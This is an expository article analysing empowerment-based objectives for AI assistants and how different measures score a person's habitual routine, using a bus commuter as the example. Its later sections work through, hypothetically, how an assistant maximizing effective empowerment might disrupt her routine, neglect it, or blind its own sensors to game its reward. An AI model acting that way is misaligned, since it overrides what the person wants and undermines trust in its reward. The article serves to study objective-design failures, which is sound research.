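# Habits and routines under objectives that maximize human empowerment

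## Empowerment as an assistant's objective, and what psychologists call a habit

Human empowerment measures, in bits, how much a person's actions influence what happens next. Several groups of AI researchers have proposed it as the objective for an assistant. Such an assistant acts to increase the person's influence over the future, rather than guessing what the person wants and fetching it. Most of the published work concerns robots, games and programming tools, but an assistant that manages someone's travel, calendar or home could have the same objective.

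Every weekday, a woman makes coffee, walks to the stop and catches the 8:05 bus, mostly thinking about other things. Suppose she has an assistant trained with rewards for increasing her influence over the future. Anyone who knows her routine can predict where she will be at 8:10, so seeing her board the bus tells an observer almost nothing new. Some measures of influence would therefore put hers close to zero for this part of the day, although she could have walked, cycled or stayed at home. Whether the assistant would score better by disrupting her routine depends on what exactly it measures and on what she gets out of doing the same thing every day.

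### Policy, entropy and mutual information

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The rider's policy at the stop might be to board the 8:05 with probability 0.95 and to walk with probability 0.05. A policy only describes what someone does, whether or not they planned it, so a careful decision and an absent-minded one can produce the same probabilities.

Entropy measures how unpredictable a variable is. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain event has an entropy of 0. The rider's 95-to-5 choice has an entropy of about 0.29 bits, which would fall to 0 if she boarded every time.

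Mutual information is how many bits knowing one variable tells you, on average, about another. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE* (short for "assistance via empowerment"), write it as a difference between two entropies:

$$I(A;S) = H(S) - H(S \mid A)$$

Here *A* is the action and *S* is the later state of the world. The formula takes the uncertainty about *S* before you know *A* and subtracts the uncertainty that remains once you know it. If someone sets a light switch at random and the lamp always responds, the switch's position carries 1 bit of information about the lamp, or 0 bits if the wire is cut.

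The mutual information is also 0 if the wire works but the person always keeps the switch up. The lamp is then always on, so there is no uncertainty for the switch to remove, even though the person could turn the lamp off at any moment. Actions can never carry more information than their own entropy, so the rider's 0.29-bit choice can carry at most 0.29 bits about whatever follows from it.

Channel capacity, a second quantity from information theory, avoids this. It is the highest mutual information that any way of choosing the input can give. For the working switch it is 1 bit, whether the person flips it at random or never touches it.

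### From a theory of animals to an objective for assistants

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) originally defined empowerment as channel capacity. In *Empowerment*, they wanted a single utility function that could guide any agent (any animal, person or machine that senses and acts) without a designer tuning it for each task. They noticed that quite different goods all give an agent more options. Sugar gives a bacterium more places to go, rank gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money gives a person more options generally. They also noted that players of the board game Othello do better, other things being equal, in positions that leave them more legal moves.

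Klyubin and colleagues asked how much information a sequence of *n* actions could carry about what the agent's sensors register *n* steps later. Counting the available actions would be too crude, because several actions can lead to the same result and one action can lead to several results. The calculation assumes that the agent is free to choose any sequence. The score is zero when the agent has no control over what it senses. This report calls the original measure capacity empowerment to distinguish it from later versions.

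In that first version, an agent maximized its own empowerment. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, applied the measure to people. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws forbid a robot to harm a human and require it to obey humans and protect itself. These laws are hard to implement in a real robot because they are written in words, and even lawyers disagree about what counts as harm. To partly replace the first law, Salge and Polani had the robot choose actions that maintain the channel capacity from the human's actions to the human's senses.

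One of their simulations has a laser that blocks a person's way but cannot hurt the robot. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, but only when the person is close enough to walk through. Positions right beside the person score badly because the robot's body is then in the way, and nobody wrote a rule for either case.

Salge and Polani stress that the measure depends on what a person could do, not on what she does. They give the example of an agent that likes having the option of jumping off a cliff but has no inclination to jump. On that reading, walking and cycling still count fully as options for the bus rider, even if she never does either. They also concede that the robot needs a model of what the person can do and perceive, and a time horizon, which the designer has to pick. With a short horizon, the robot will misjudge anything that reduces a person's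 options now but increases them later, such as buying a monthly bus pass.

### Why designers like it

The main alternative is to infer a person's goal from their behavior and help them reach it. Du and colleagues show how this can fail, using the example of a robot that controls four doors. The person is heading for door C, but the robot wrongly infers B and opens that instead. A robot that maximizes the person's empowerment has reason to open both B and C. Opening A or D wouldn't give the person any more options, because A is too small for them and D leads to the same place as C.

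They then ran a grid simulation in which heavy blocks trapped a simulated person and only the robot could move them. When the person was at the center of the grid and the robot treated every square as a possible goal, the person reached the goal in 50% of trials with goal inference and 100% with empowerment. When the robot had only two candidate goals, including the true one, goal inference also succeeded every time and was faster, averaging 2.57 steps against 4.8. Empowerment therefore has the advantage when there are many possible goals or the robot's list of them is wrong. A commuter who goes to the same office every day is close to the opposite case, because her destination is very easy to infer.

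*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) gives further reasons not to infer people's goals: people act against their own aims, do not always know them, and change them, and an assistant that optimizes a slightly wrong guess can do real damage. The paper instead uses effective empowerment, which measures how much information a person's actions carry about future states, given how the person actually behaves. An assistant can estimate this from ordinary observation, but it can never observe all the ways the person might have behaved. The paper also presents the new measure as an advantage because the assistant then helps people reach the states they actually seek, rather than every possible state. It proves that, over a long enough horizon, effective empowerment gives a lower bound on the (squared) average reward the person obtains. The proof assumes that every state is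 reachable and that the rewards a person might be pursuing favor no state over any other. A commuter's wants do favor some states over others, so the proof gives her little assurance.

The most recent version of this objective, in Heitzig and Potham's *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), still avoids guessing a person's goals but no longer uses channel capacity to measure empowerment. Heitzig and Potham regard attaining goals as a key aspect of power, and they object that channel capacity has no clear interpretation in those terms. Their alternative, here called goal-attainment power, scores how many possible goals a person could reach, and how reliably, if the person pursued them. Someone who can choose among eight different goals and be sure of attaining whichever she picks has 3 bits. The assistant needs no belief about her actual goal, but it does need a model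 of how she would behave if she had each one. Heitzig and Potham describe it as a working hypothesis that an assistant built this way would be useful as well as safe. Their paper is theoretical, and they leave the empirical testing to a companion paper.

### Habit, routine, cue and automaticity

A habit is a learned response that a familiar cue triggers with little thought or regard for the current goal. The cue can be a place, another person or the preceding action; for the rider, it might be the front door closing behind her. Wood and Rünger (2016), in *Psychology of Habit*, treat two features as defining: recurring cues trigger the response, and short-term changes in what the person wants do not much alter it. Habitual responses are usually also fast, low-effort and rigid.

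Automaticity is the degree to which an action starts and runs without intention, attention or effort. Stojanovic, Fries and Grund (2021), in *Self-Efficacy in Habit Building*, list the four traditional marks of an automatic action: the person is unaware of it, does not intend it, spends no effort on it and cannot control it. They describe an action with all four marks as a hypothetical extreme. Real habits have each mark to a greater or lesser degree.

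Psychologists disagree on what "habit" refers to. Gardner, Rebar and colleagues (2024), in *What is habit and how can it be used to change real-world behaviour?*, use the word only for the mental process in which a cue produces an impulse to act, and call the resulting action habitual behavior. On their account, a stronger impulse can always override the habitual one. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) describe a professor who heads for the door he has used for years, although he knows it is closed for renovation, and changes course once he notices.

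A routine is a regularly repeated sequence of actions, which may be deliberate, habitual or both. An observer, or an assistant with access to a travel log, can see the routine but would need more evidence to tell whether there is a habit behind it. In *Creature of Habit*, Ersche, Lim and colleagues (2017) surveyed 362 American adults and found that their answers fell into two separate scales, one for liking regularity, such as always trying to get the same seat on the bus, and one for acting on autopilot. The correlation between the scales was only 0.14, so how much people like routine is a very weak predictor of how automatically they act. The correlation may differ for commuting, because ten of the eleven autopilot items concern food, most of them snacking.

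Habit also differs from skill. Gardner and colleagues distinguish between starting an action and carrying it out. In their example, a person may decide to shower and then wash on autopilot, or step into the shower on autopilot and then wash with care. Skill concerns how a person carries out an action. A practiced driver changes gear without thinking, but seeing a car does not automatically prompt them to drive.

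A deliberate rule such as "If it rains, I take the bus" also ties an action to a cue. Psychologists call this kind of if-then plan an implementation intention. According to Wood and Rünger, such plans guide behavior mainly while they agree with what the person explicitly wants. If the rider decides that the bus is a waste of money, she drops the rule the same day, but if taking the bus is a habit, she may still walk to the stop on Monday. Researchers dispute how often this happens. Gardner and colleagues point out that laboratory animals commonly keep up a habit after its goal has lost value, but that this finding does not reliably replicate in people outside the laboratory. They add that habit and intention usually lead to the same action, since people tend to repeat what they meant to do in the first place.

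### How repetition in a stable setting forms a habit

Habits start out as choices. The rider first took the 8:05 because it got her to work on time. Each time she did the same thing in the same setting and got an acceptable result, the association in memory between the setting and the action grew a little stronger, partly through reward and partly because the two kept occurring together. After enough repetitions, the setting alone brings the action to mind. Carden and Wood (2018) describe this as a gradual transfer of control from intentions to habit. People tend not to notice the transfer and keep explaining what they do by their goals.

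Habits depend heavily on a stable setting. Ersche and colleagues mention making breakfast in a friend's kitchen, where the usual movements suddenly need attention. Two hundred bus rides from twenty different stops would presumably build a much weaker habit than two hundred from the same stop.

Habits form slowly enough for researchers to track. Stojanovic and colleagues studied 91 university students who each used a phone app to build a new study habit of 10 to 30 minutes, tied to a fixed moment such as after brushing their teeth in the evening. The students rated how automatic the habit felt after every session, and the ratings rose with repetition over 2,574 sessions. The app showed students a graph of their scores, which may have raised the later ratings.

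Much of ordinary life offers the conditions for habits to form. Wood and Rünger cite research in which people noted once an hour what they were doing, and about 43% of the actions were ones they did almost daily, usually in the same context. This figure counts repeated actions, which aren't necessarily habits, although the participants often said they had been thinking about something else at the time.

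### The apparent conflict

William James, whom Stojanovic and colleagues quote at the start of their paper, wanted people to hand over as much of daily life as possible to "the effortless custody of automatism" to free the mind for its proper work. The idea survives in modern habit research, where Wood and Rünger call habits the efficient default, which a person can override when there is reason to. A rider who doesn't have to decide how to get to work can think about something else on the walk to the stop.

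Some empowerment research treats the same predictability as a sign of low empowerment. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, 2025) trained a programming assistant on the principle that a person writing boilerplate, the standard code that many programs need, has low empowerment because their actions are easy to predict and so carry little information about the future. The assistant learns to write the predictable code itself and to stop where the programmer's next move becomes hard to guess. Few programmers will miss typing boilerplate, and participants in an 18-person study preferred this assistant to a baseline 78% of the time. Ellis and colleagues were writing about code, and extending the principle to habits is an inference from the published formulas. But the definition of effective empowerment does not distinguish between a predictable line of code and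 a predictable bus ride. An assistant that maximizes effective empowerment would therefore treat the rider's predictability as an absence of control, even though habit psychology considers it a benefit to her.

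## How each measure of empowerment scores a routine

Whether an assistant's objective penalizes a routine depends on which measure of empowerment its designers chose. Capacity empowerment and a proxy for it that is easier to compute do not depend on the person's habits. Effective empowerment is zero for a person whose behavior is perfectly regular. A routine lowers goal-attainment power, which is measured in bits, only if it hinders the person when she wants something else.

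The bus rider can illustrate all four measures. Suppose she can get to work by bus, by bicycle, on foot or by taxi. Each option works whenever she tries it, and each puts her in a different place at 8:10. Suppose also that she takes the bus on 97% of workdays and each of the alternatives on 1%.

### Capacity empowerment

Du and colleagues write capacity empowerment as

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(A \mid s)} I(A; S_T \mid s)$$

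Here *s* is the person's present situation, *A* is a sequence of actions lasting *T* steps, and *S<sub>T</sub>* is the situation afterward. The rider reaches the maximum when each way of traveling has a probability of 25%. This distribution has an entropy of 2 bits, and her position at 8:10 always reveals how she traveled, so her capacity empowerment is 2 bits.

Du and colleagues call the even spread a probing distribution. It is used only to calculate the score, not to choose actions, so the rider scores 2 bits whether she takes the bus every day, on 97% of days, or never.

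Her score changes only if her options change. A flat tire would leave her three ways to travel and a score of log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. The score also depends on when the assistant checks her location and in how much detail. If it checked at 9:00 instead of 8:10, all four routes would have led to the same desk and her score would be 0, as would an erratic commuter's. Capacity empowerment has no bias against routines, though it has other faults, including that it rewards influence nobody wants.

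### The spread of end states

Capacity is slow to compute, so for their experiments with people Du and colleagues replaced it with a proxy. From the present situation, a program simulates several futures in which actions are random, and then measures how far apart the futures end up:

$$\text{score}(s) = \operatorname{Var}(S_T) \quad \text{under random actions from } s$$

In a test of the proxy, 20 people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing site. An assistant shared the controls, and at each moment the program simulated 10 random futures and computed the variance of the lander's final positions. People landed successfully 33% of the time when the assistant's reward included this variance, and 17% when it did not.

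Like capacity, the proxy does not depend on her habits, because it is computed from random simulated actions rather than her own. Suppose that by 8:10 she would be 1 kilometer from home on foot, 2 by bus, 3 by bicycle and 4 by taxi. The variance of these positions is 1.25 square kilometers, however often she chooses each.

The score measures distance, though, and more distance does not always mean more choice. If the taxi took a faster road and got 8 kilometers away, the variance would rise to 7.25 although she still had four options. Random noise can also raise the score. Du and colleagues say the proxy assumes that noise is equally strong everywhere and small compared with the effect of the actions. With erratic traffic, a rider whose only option was the bus would end up in different places on different mornings, and that spread would raise her score.

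### Effective empowerment

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* replaces the hypothetical spread of actions with the person's actual policy:

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, I(a_t; s^+ \mid s_t)\right]$$

The policies of the human and the assistant (a robot, in the paper) are π<sub>H</sub> and π<sub>R</sub>. At each step *t*, the formula measures how much the person's action *a<sub>t</sub>* reveals about *s*<sup>+</sup>, the situation at some randomly chosen later time. It then sums these amounts over all steps, giving later steps less weight through the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. The formula contains no maximum, so what the person usually does determines the score.

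To compare this with the other measures, take a single morning's choice and look at 8:10. The rider's actions then carry

$$-0.97 \log_2 0.97 - 3 \times 0.01 \log_2 0.01 = 0.24 \text{ bits}$$

If she took the bus every day, the score would be 0.

Individual mornings contribute very unequally to the average score. The assistant learns from a reward that estimates how much more likely the later situation was given the observed action than it was beforehand. On a bus morning, the rider was already 97% likely to be on the bus, and seeing her choose it raises that to 100%, which is worth log₂(1/0.97) = 0.04 bits. On a cycling morning, the probability rises from 1% to 100%, which is worth 6.64 bits. A single bicycle ride therefore earns about as much as 150 bus rides, even though she had equal control over where she went on both kinds of morning.

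### Why predictable actions must score low

The rule that actions cannot carry more information than their own entropy takes two short steps to prove. The uncertainty about an action *A* and an outcome *S* taken together is the same whichever of them you learn first:

$$H(A) + H(S \mid A) = H(S) + H(A \mid S)$$

Rearranging this gives a second way to write mutual information:

$$I(A;S) = H(S) - H(S \mid A) = H(A) - H(A \mid S)$$

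The last term, *H(A | S)*, is the uncertainty about the action that remains once you know the outcome. Uncertainty about which of several actions someone took can never be negative, so

$$I(A;S) \le H(A)$$

The same steps work if every term is also conditioned on the current situation, so each term in the sum for effective empowerment is at most the entropy of the person's action in that situation. If she always does the same thing in the same situation, every term is 0, even if she could have a very large effect by doing something else.

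A low score therefore shows that a person is predictable, but not whether she lacks influence. As with the light switch, the rider would score 0 whether or not she had influence, so designers who read the score as a measure of control would treat a commuter who is content with her routine as if she were stranded.

Mistakes raise the score. Suppose the rider wants the bus every morning, but on 3% of mornings she absent-mindedly cycles, walks or takes a taxi instead. Her score is 0.24 bits, and it would fall to 0 if she stopped making mistakes.

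### Goal-attainment power

For each possible goal *g*, Heitzig and Potham compute a capability between 0 and 1:

$$C(s,g) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } g \text{ holds in } s \\ 0 & \text{if the episode has ended without } g \\ \gamma_h \, \mathbb{E}[C(s',g)] & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The expectation is over the next situation *s′*, given how the assistant expects the person to act when she has goal *g*. The discount γ<sub>h</sub> makes goals count for less the longer they take to reach. Without it, capability is simply the probability of reaching the goal. They then combine the capabilities into one score:

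$$I_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} C(s,g)^{\zeta}$$

Let the rider's possible goals be the four ways of traveling, and ignore the discount. If each way works whenever she wants it, all four capabilities are 1 and her score is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. How often she wants each one doesn't matter. (Heitzig and Potham normally require that some goal already holds in every situation. "Still at home" would then be a fifth goal and the score 2.32 bits. They drop the requirement when they compare their measure with capacity, and the example does the same.)

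Unlike capacity, this measure can account for a habit that gets in the way. In an appendix, Heitzig and Potham suggest modeling a person as following a habitual default with some probability and otherwise choosing more or less rationally. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), which presents an earlier version of their theory, lists habits among the things a model of human behavior should reflect and lets the weight on habit vary with the situation and the goal.

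Suppose the rider's default is the bus, and the default takes over 20% of the time. When she wants the bus she always gets it, because habit and choice lead to the same place. When she wants to cycle, she succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise finds herself at the bus stop. Psychologists call this a slip of action. With the exponent ζ set to 2, her score is

$$\log_2(1 + 3 \times 0.8^2) = \log_2 2.92 = 1.55 \text{ bits}$$

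The habit lowers her score by 0.45 bits. If it never took over against her wishes, her score would not drop. If it always took over, only the bus would remain attainable and her score would be 0.

The exponent determines how heavily the score penalizes unreliable options. With an exponent of 1, the same slips would leave her 1.77 bits, and with 3 they would leave 1.34. Heitzig and Potham require that two certain options count for more than two coin tosses, which implies that the exponent must exceed 1. Their main argument for 2 is symmetry. If an app assigned the rider one of the four routes at random, whatever she wanted, each goal would have a capability of 0.25. An exponent of 2 would then give a score of −2 bits, as far below zero as full control is above it. This is an argument from mathematical neatness, and a designer who cared more or less about slips could reasonably choose another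 value.

The following table compares the measures, using the distances above for the spread of end states and assuming punctual traffic.

| The rider's case | Capacity empowerment | Spread of end states | Effective empowerment | Goal-attainment power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants each route equally often and takes it | 2 bits | 1.25 km² | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Takes the bus on 97% of days, free to switch | 2 bits | 1.25 km² | 0.24 bits | 2 bits |
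| Always takes the bus, free to switch | 2 bits | 1.25 km² | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Always takes the bus, and would slip back to it 20% of the time if she wanted another route | 2 bits | 1.25 km² | 0 bits | 1.55 bits |
| Has only the bus | 0 bits | 0 km² | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Has an app that picks her route at random | 0 bits | 1.25 km² | 0 bits | −2 bits |

Goal-attainment power is the only one of the four measures that distinguishes a harmless routine from an obstructive one. Calculating it requires knowing what she would do on a morning when she wanted to cycle, and a travel log full of bus rides contains almost no such mornings. If the assistant mistook the 97% of days on which she takes the bus for the probability that habit would override a wish to do something else, it would estimate her chance of taking each alternative when she wanted it at 0.03 and her power at 0.004 bits, nearly the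 same result as effective empowerment gives.

### How the measures relate

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove that quantities like these form a chain:

$$B(s) \le I(G;\xi \mid s) \le I(A \to \xi \mid s) \le \mathfrak{E}(s)$$

The term on the right is capacity, in a version that lets the person react to events as they unfold. The term next to it is the information that the person's actual behavior sends into the world, which is closely related to effective empowerment. The arrow marks directed information, a form of mutual information that follows the order of events. For a single choice, directed information is the same as ordinary mutual information.

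The second term from the left, goal revelation, is the number of bits an observer would learn about the person's goal *G* by watching the trajectory ξ (the series of situations she passes through). *B* is a minimum for goal revelation, calculated from goal-attainment power. If people usually reach their goals, an observer can usually guess the goal from the result, so the result must contain some minimum amount of information about the goal.

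For example, a commuter might want each of the four routes equally often but slip back to the bus on 20% of the mornings when she wants another one. Her capacity is 2 bits. She takes the bus 40% of the time and each other route 20% of the time, so the entropy of her route choices is 1.92 bits. An observer learns only 1.38 bits about which route she wanted, because some bus mornings are slips. Her goal-attainment power is 1.55 bits, and the minimum calculated from it is 0.73 bits.

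Actual behavior cannot score above capacity, because capacity is the maximum over all possible behavior. The trajectory cannot contain more information about the goal than it receives from the actions, because the goal affects the world only through the actions. The difference between 1.92 and 1.38 bits is what Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call goal-blind influence, the variation in the person's actions that her goals do not explain. For this commuter, it consists entirely of slips. The paper discloses that Claude, Anthropic's language model, carried out the derivations, but the links rest on standard results in information theory and the proofs are short enough to check by hand.

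If a person pursues each goal in a fixed way, an observer who knows the goal learns nothing more from the person's actions. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call this deterministic pursuit the typical case, since rational pursuit tends towards it. They conclude that pursuing a goal and maximizing directed information are "opposite activities", because maximizing directed information requires randomness that a goal-seeker avoids.

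Such a person's actions may still carry information if her goals vary. A commuter who reliably takes the route she wants can generate the full 2 bits if she wants a different one each morning, but she generates none if she always wants the bus, even if she thinks it over carefully each time. For people who reliably do what they intend, a measure based on actual behavior therefore reflects how much their goals vary, whether or not habit is involved.

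The steady bus rider also shows where the lower end of the chain stops applying. Her goal-attainment power is 2 bits, so the minimum for goal revelation is also 2 bits, provided the observer initially considers all four goals equally likely, as a stranger at the bus stop might. An assistant that has managed her calendar for a year already expects her trips, so they reveal nothing new to it.

The measures can disagree even about people without habits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 50 situations each. A simulated person had eight actions and five equally likely goals, and always took the best action for the goal. The same situation scored highest on both capacity and goal revelation in 57.8% of environments. For goal revelation and the minimum based on goal-attainment power, the figure was 41.8%. The setup favored agreement, since every possible outcome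 was also a possible goal.

### Different goals, same behavior

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use the term goal-policy aliasing for cases in which different goals produce the same behavior. Let *Z* stand for the behavior that a goal produces, so that two goals leading to identical conduct share one value of *Z*. The uncertainty about the goal that remains after watching someone then splits in two:

$$H(G \mid \xi, s) = H(G \mid Z, s) + H(Z \mid \xi, s)$$

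The first term is aliasing. The second covers different behaviors that produce the same trajectory, so an observer cannot tell them apart. Watching someone can never reveal more about her goal than *H(Z | s)*, the variety of her behavior. In the paper's example, a hundred goals lead to only two kinds of behavior, so watching her can reveal at most 1 bit.

The commuter's reasons for traveling can vary much more than her route. One morning she wants to save money, another to read, a third to keep warm and a fourth to arrive with dry shoes. If all four goals lead her to take the bus, her goals have 2 bits of variety and her behavior has none.

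Aliasing looks like a formal counterpart of habit. A habit is largely insensitive to what the person currently wants, and aliasing means that the policy stays the same when the goal changes. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do not discuss habit, so this reading is an inference from their definition, and it has two problems.

Aliasing also occurs without any habit. In the simulations just described, two or more goals shared a best action in 33.1% of situations, although every simulated person chose perfectly. For example, the bus may be the best way to save money, read, keep warm and stay dry, so a rider who chooses perfectly would take it for any of those goals. A habitual rider would take it even on a morning when she wanted exercise and had meant to cycle. The two riders behave identically as long as the bus suits their goals. Goal-attainment power can distinguish them because it measures whether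 a rider still gets what she wants when her goal changes, which aliasing does not measure.

The other problem is that the strict definition of aliasing covers only habits that no goal can interrupt. It requires that the goal make no difference to what the person does in any situation that could arise, but real habits vary in strength. The commuter who slips back to the bus 20% of the time still behaves differently for each of her four goals, so she shows no aliasing under this definition. Her habit appears instead in the second term, as 0.62 bits of uncertainty about what she intended. If you see her on the bus, there is a 37.5% chance that she meant to travel some other way.

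### What the reward guarantee is worth to a regular person

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* states its lower bound on reward in this theorem:

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}} \le \frac{\beta}{e} \, J$$

*J* is the average reward the person obtains, on a scale from 0 to 1, over all the rewards she might be pursuing. β measures how consistently she picks the better action, and *e* is about 2.718. Rearranging the theorem shows that *J* is at least *e*√ℰ/β.

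For a perfectly regular commuter, ℰ is 0, so the theorem's lower bound on her reward is 0, which holds for everyone. The theorem gives no upper bound, so someone with a low score may be doing badly or very well, and the commuter may be getting exactly what she wants from the 8:05. The lower bound also shrinks as β grows, so for a given score it is lowest for the people who choose most consistently.

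The theorem's assumptions that the horizon is long and that every state can be reached have little to do with routines, but its other two assumptions matter more.

The person must be Boltzmann-rational, meaning that the probability that she picks an action rises exponentially with its value to her. Habitual behavior can meet this requirement when the habit agrees with her aims, as most habits do. But when a habit overrides what she wants, her most likely action is the one she has repeated most, regardless of its value to her that day.

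Because the possible rewards are spread evenly, the assistant has no reason, before watching the rider, to think she values being at the office at nine on a Tuesday more than standing in a random field. The paper suggests this spread could be a prior belief about one person, a set of skills she might try out, or a population of people with different aims. An even spread is at least a fair starting point for a population, but then the guarantee covers the average member and not the rider in particular, who keeps returning to the same few states.

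An intermediate step in the proof shows that the score depends on the variety of possible rewards. Over a long horizon, this step bounds the information between her actions and future states by the information between her actions and her reward function. If she has one settled aim, her reward function is certain, so her actions give no information about it. Her score must then approach 0 however well she does.

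According to the paper, the argument also works for uneven rewards if the objective includes a correction term that favors states people are more likely to want. For the rider, this term would presumably reward the assistant for getting her to the office on time, which would remove much of the bias against her routine. But to set the term, the assistant would have to infer what she tends to want, and empowerment was meant to avoid that kind of inference.

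The paper acknowledges that empowerment can conflict with what people want. It gives the example of a family that chooses to have a child and so has fewer places to go on vacation, and says that an assistant should not stand in the way. That family gives up real options, whereas the bus rider has given up none and her effective empowerment is still zero.

### What the assistant counts as the situation

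Effective empowerment measures how informative an action is given the situation, so the score depends on what the assistant includes in the situation. Suppose a second commuter cycles on dry days and takes the bus on wet ones, and half the days are dry. An assistant that knows only the time of day finds the two choices equally likely and gives her a score of 1 bit. If it also checks the weather, it can predict her choice every morning and gives her a score of 0, even though her behavior is the same.

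The bus rider's 0.24 bits could fall to zero in the same way. Perhaps she walks only when the drivers strike, cycles only on the first warm day of spring and takes a taxi only when she has a flight to catch. An assistant with access to the news, the forecast and her calendar could then predict how she travels each day.

Memory has a similar effect. The theoretical part of *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* counts all past states and all of the person's past actions as part of the situation. Someone who alternates strictly between bus and bicycle scores 1 bit if the assistant looks at each day separately, and 0 bits if it remembers yesterday. Extra detail can lower the average entropy of a person's actions but never raise it, and the same is true of the ceiling on her score. As such an assistant learns more about someone with regular habits, she will therefore appear less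 empowered.

Leaving out detail does not solve the problem, because the score then counts correlation as influence. When the assistant leaves the weather out of the situation, the second commuter's choice of the bus strongly predicts wet streets at 8:10. If the later state includes whether the streets are wet, her score then includes control over the rain. The assistant can prevent this only by including the weather in the situation, and then her score drops to 0.

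Capacity empowerment is less sensitive to such details. She could still cycle in the rain, so both options count whether or not the assistant knows the forecast. Goal-attainment power does depend on the situation, which makes psychological sense because habits respond to cues. The chance of a slip may be high at her own front door and close to zero outside a hotel in another city.

With effective empowerment, an assistant that controlled its own sensors could raise her score by no longer looking at her calendar, even though nothing in her life had changed. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* warns more generally that an agent that can restrict the information in its own observations may game its reward instead of helping.

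## What the assistant would do to a routine

The bus rider's low score matters only if the assistant can raise it. An assistant that maximizes effective empowerment could raise it by making her less predictable (disruption), or by doing the predictable parts of her day for her so that she reaches an open decision sooner (takeover). It could also stop looking after the things her routine depends on, since a regular morning adds nothing to the score (neglect). All three follow from the published formulas, but researchers have built and tested only takeover, and only for computer code.

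### Disruption

The rider takes the bus on 97% of workdays, and her choice carries 0.24 bits. Suppose the assistant could alter her mornings so that she took the bus on 55% of them and each alternative on 15%. Her choice would then carry

$$-0.55 \log_2 0.55 - 3 \times 0.15 \log_2 0.15 = 1.71 \text{ bits}$$

Her score is now seven times as high, but if she still wants the bus every morning, she catches it on only 55% of days instead of 97%. The score would keep rising until she used all four routes equally often, when it would reach 2 bits and she would catch the bus one day in four.

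Small disruptions produce the most gain for their size. Lowering the probability of her usual choice from 97% to 85%, with 5% for each alternative, adds 0.61 bits, while lowering it from 55% to 25% adds only 0.29. An assistant could therefore get much of the gain through changes that she might attribute to bad luck.

The variation has to come from her own actions. If the assistant picked her route at random, she would have no influence and her score would be 0. Random suggestions would also fail if she always followed them, because the suggestion on her phone is part of the situation and her response to it would be as predictable as a habit. The algorithm in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* takes the assistant's latest action into account when it estimates the person's influence. The assistant would have to bring her into situations where even a well-informed observer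 could not predict her actions.

One way to disrupt a habit is to remove its cue, because habits depend on a stable setting. A home assistant that controls the alarm clock and the locks could wake a bus rider at irregular times or send her out through the back door. But habit and intention usually agree, so she may remember that she wants the bus and walk round to the stop.

In the Boltzmann model of choice, the odds between two options depend on the difference in their value to her, multiplied by how consistently she picks the better one. Odds of 97 to 1 need a product of about 4.6, and odds of 55 to 15 need about 1.3. To move her from the first odds to the second, the assistant would have to remove roughly 70% of the bus's advantage or reduce her consistency by the same proportion. It could send the departure alert late, so that she misses the bus, or find her a cheap taxi, which she might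 welcome. If both spread her choices equally, they raise her effective empowerment by the same amount, so the increase does not show whether the assistant has helped her or got in her way.

The variation must also affect later situations. Whether she drinks coffee or tea makes little difference an hour later, so the assistant would gain little by making that choice less predictable. And the variation must last. If she can no longer take the bus and starts cycling every day, her score soon drops back to 0, so the assistant would have to keep her from settling into any new routine.

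Errors in the assistant's estimates could make repeated changes look even better. Suppose her behavior had just changed to taking the bus on 55% of mornings and each of the other three options on 15%. An assistant that still expected the bus on 97% of mornings would credit each choice of another option with 6.64 bits. Her average would be about 3 bits, above the 2-bit maximum for four options. The error would disappear as the assistant learned the new pattern, but another change would inflate the estimate again.

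### Whether any simulated person had a routine to lose

No experiment has shown an assistant disrupting a routine to raise an empowerment score. The published experiments could hardly have shown this, because the people in them had no routines of the relevant kind.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* tested effective empowerment in two simulated settings. One was a harder version of the grid in which blocks trap a person and the assistant can push the blocks aside. With two blocks, the new method did about as well as the variance proxy of Du and colleagues, though it learned more slowly. With more blocks, up to ten, the new method earned much higher rewards, and the proxy did worse than an assistant that moved at random.

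The other setting was Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. A program trained to copy recorded play took the role of the human cook, and the assistant moved ingredients and dishes. The table gives the average reward in three kitchen layouts.

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferring the person's reward | Variance proxy | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
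| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In the ring-shaped kitchen, the trained assistant waited for the human cook to put an onion in an empty pot and then added one of its own, although another pot was nearly full. The paper interprets this as following the human's lead, which is nearly the opposite of disrupting a routine.

The simulated person in the grid heads for a goal that the assistant cannot see, and in Du and colleagues' original benchmark the goal changed from trial to trial. This makes the person's steps hard to predict unless a block limits where the person can go. Clearing the block therefore both helps the person and raises the score. The rider's case is different because she has the same goal every day and nothing is in her way.

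The copied cook more closely resembles a person acting from habit, because it goes straight from a situation to a move without representing a goal. But its behavior is fixed, so repetition cannot strengthen its tendencies. It also has no intentions, so it cannot slip into doing the usual thing when it meant to do something else. The rewards show that the assistant did not hinder the cooking overall. They are little evidence of how it would affect someone who has made the same soup every evening for a year, and the paper acknowledges that the method was not tested with real people.

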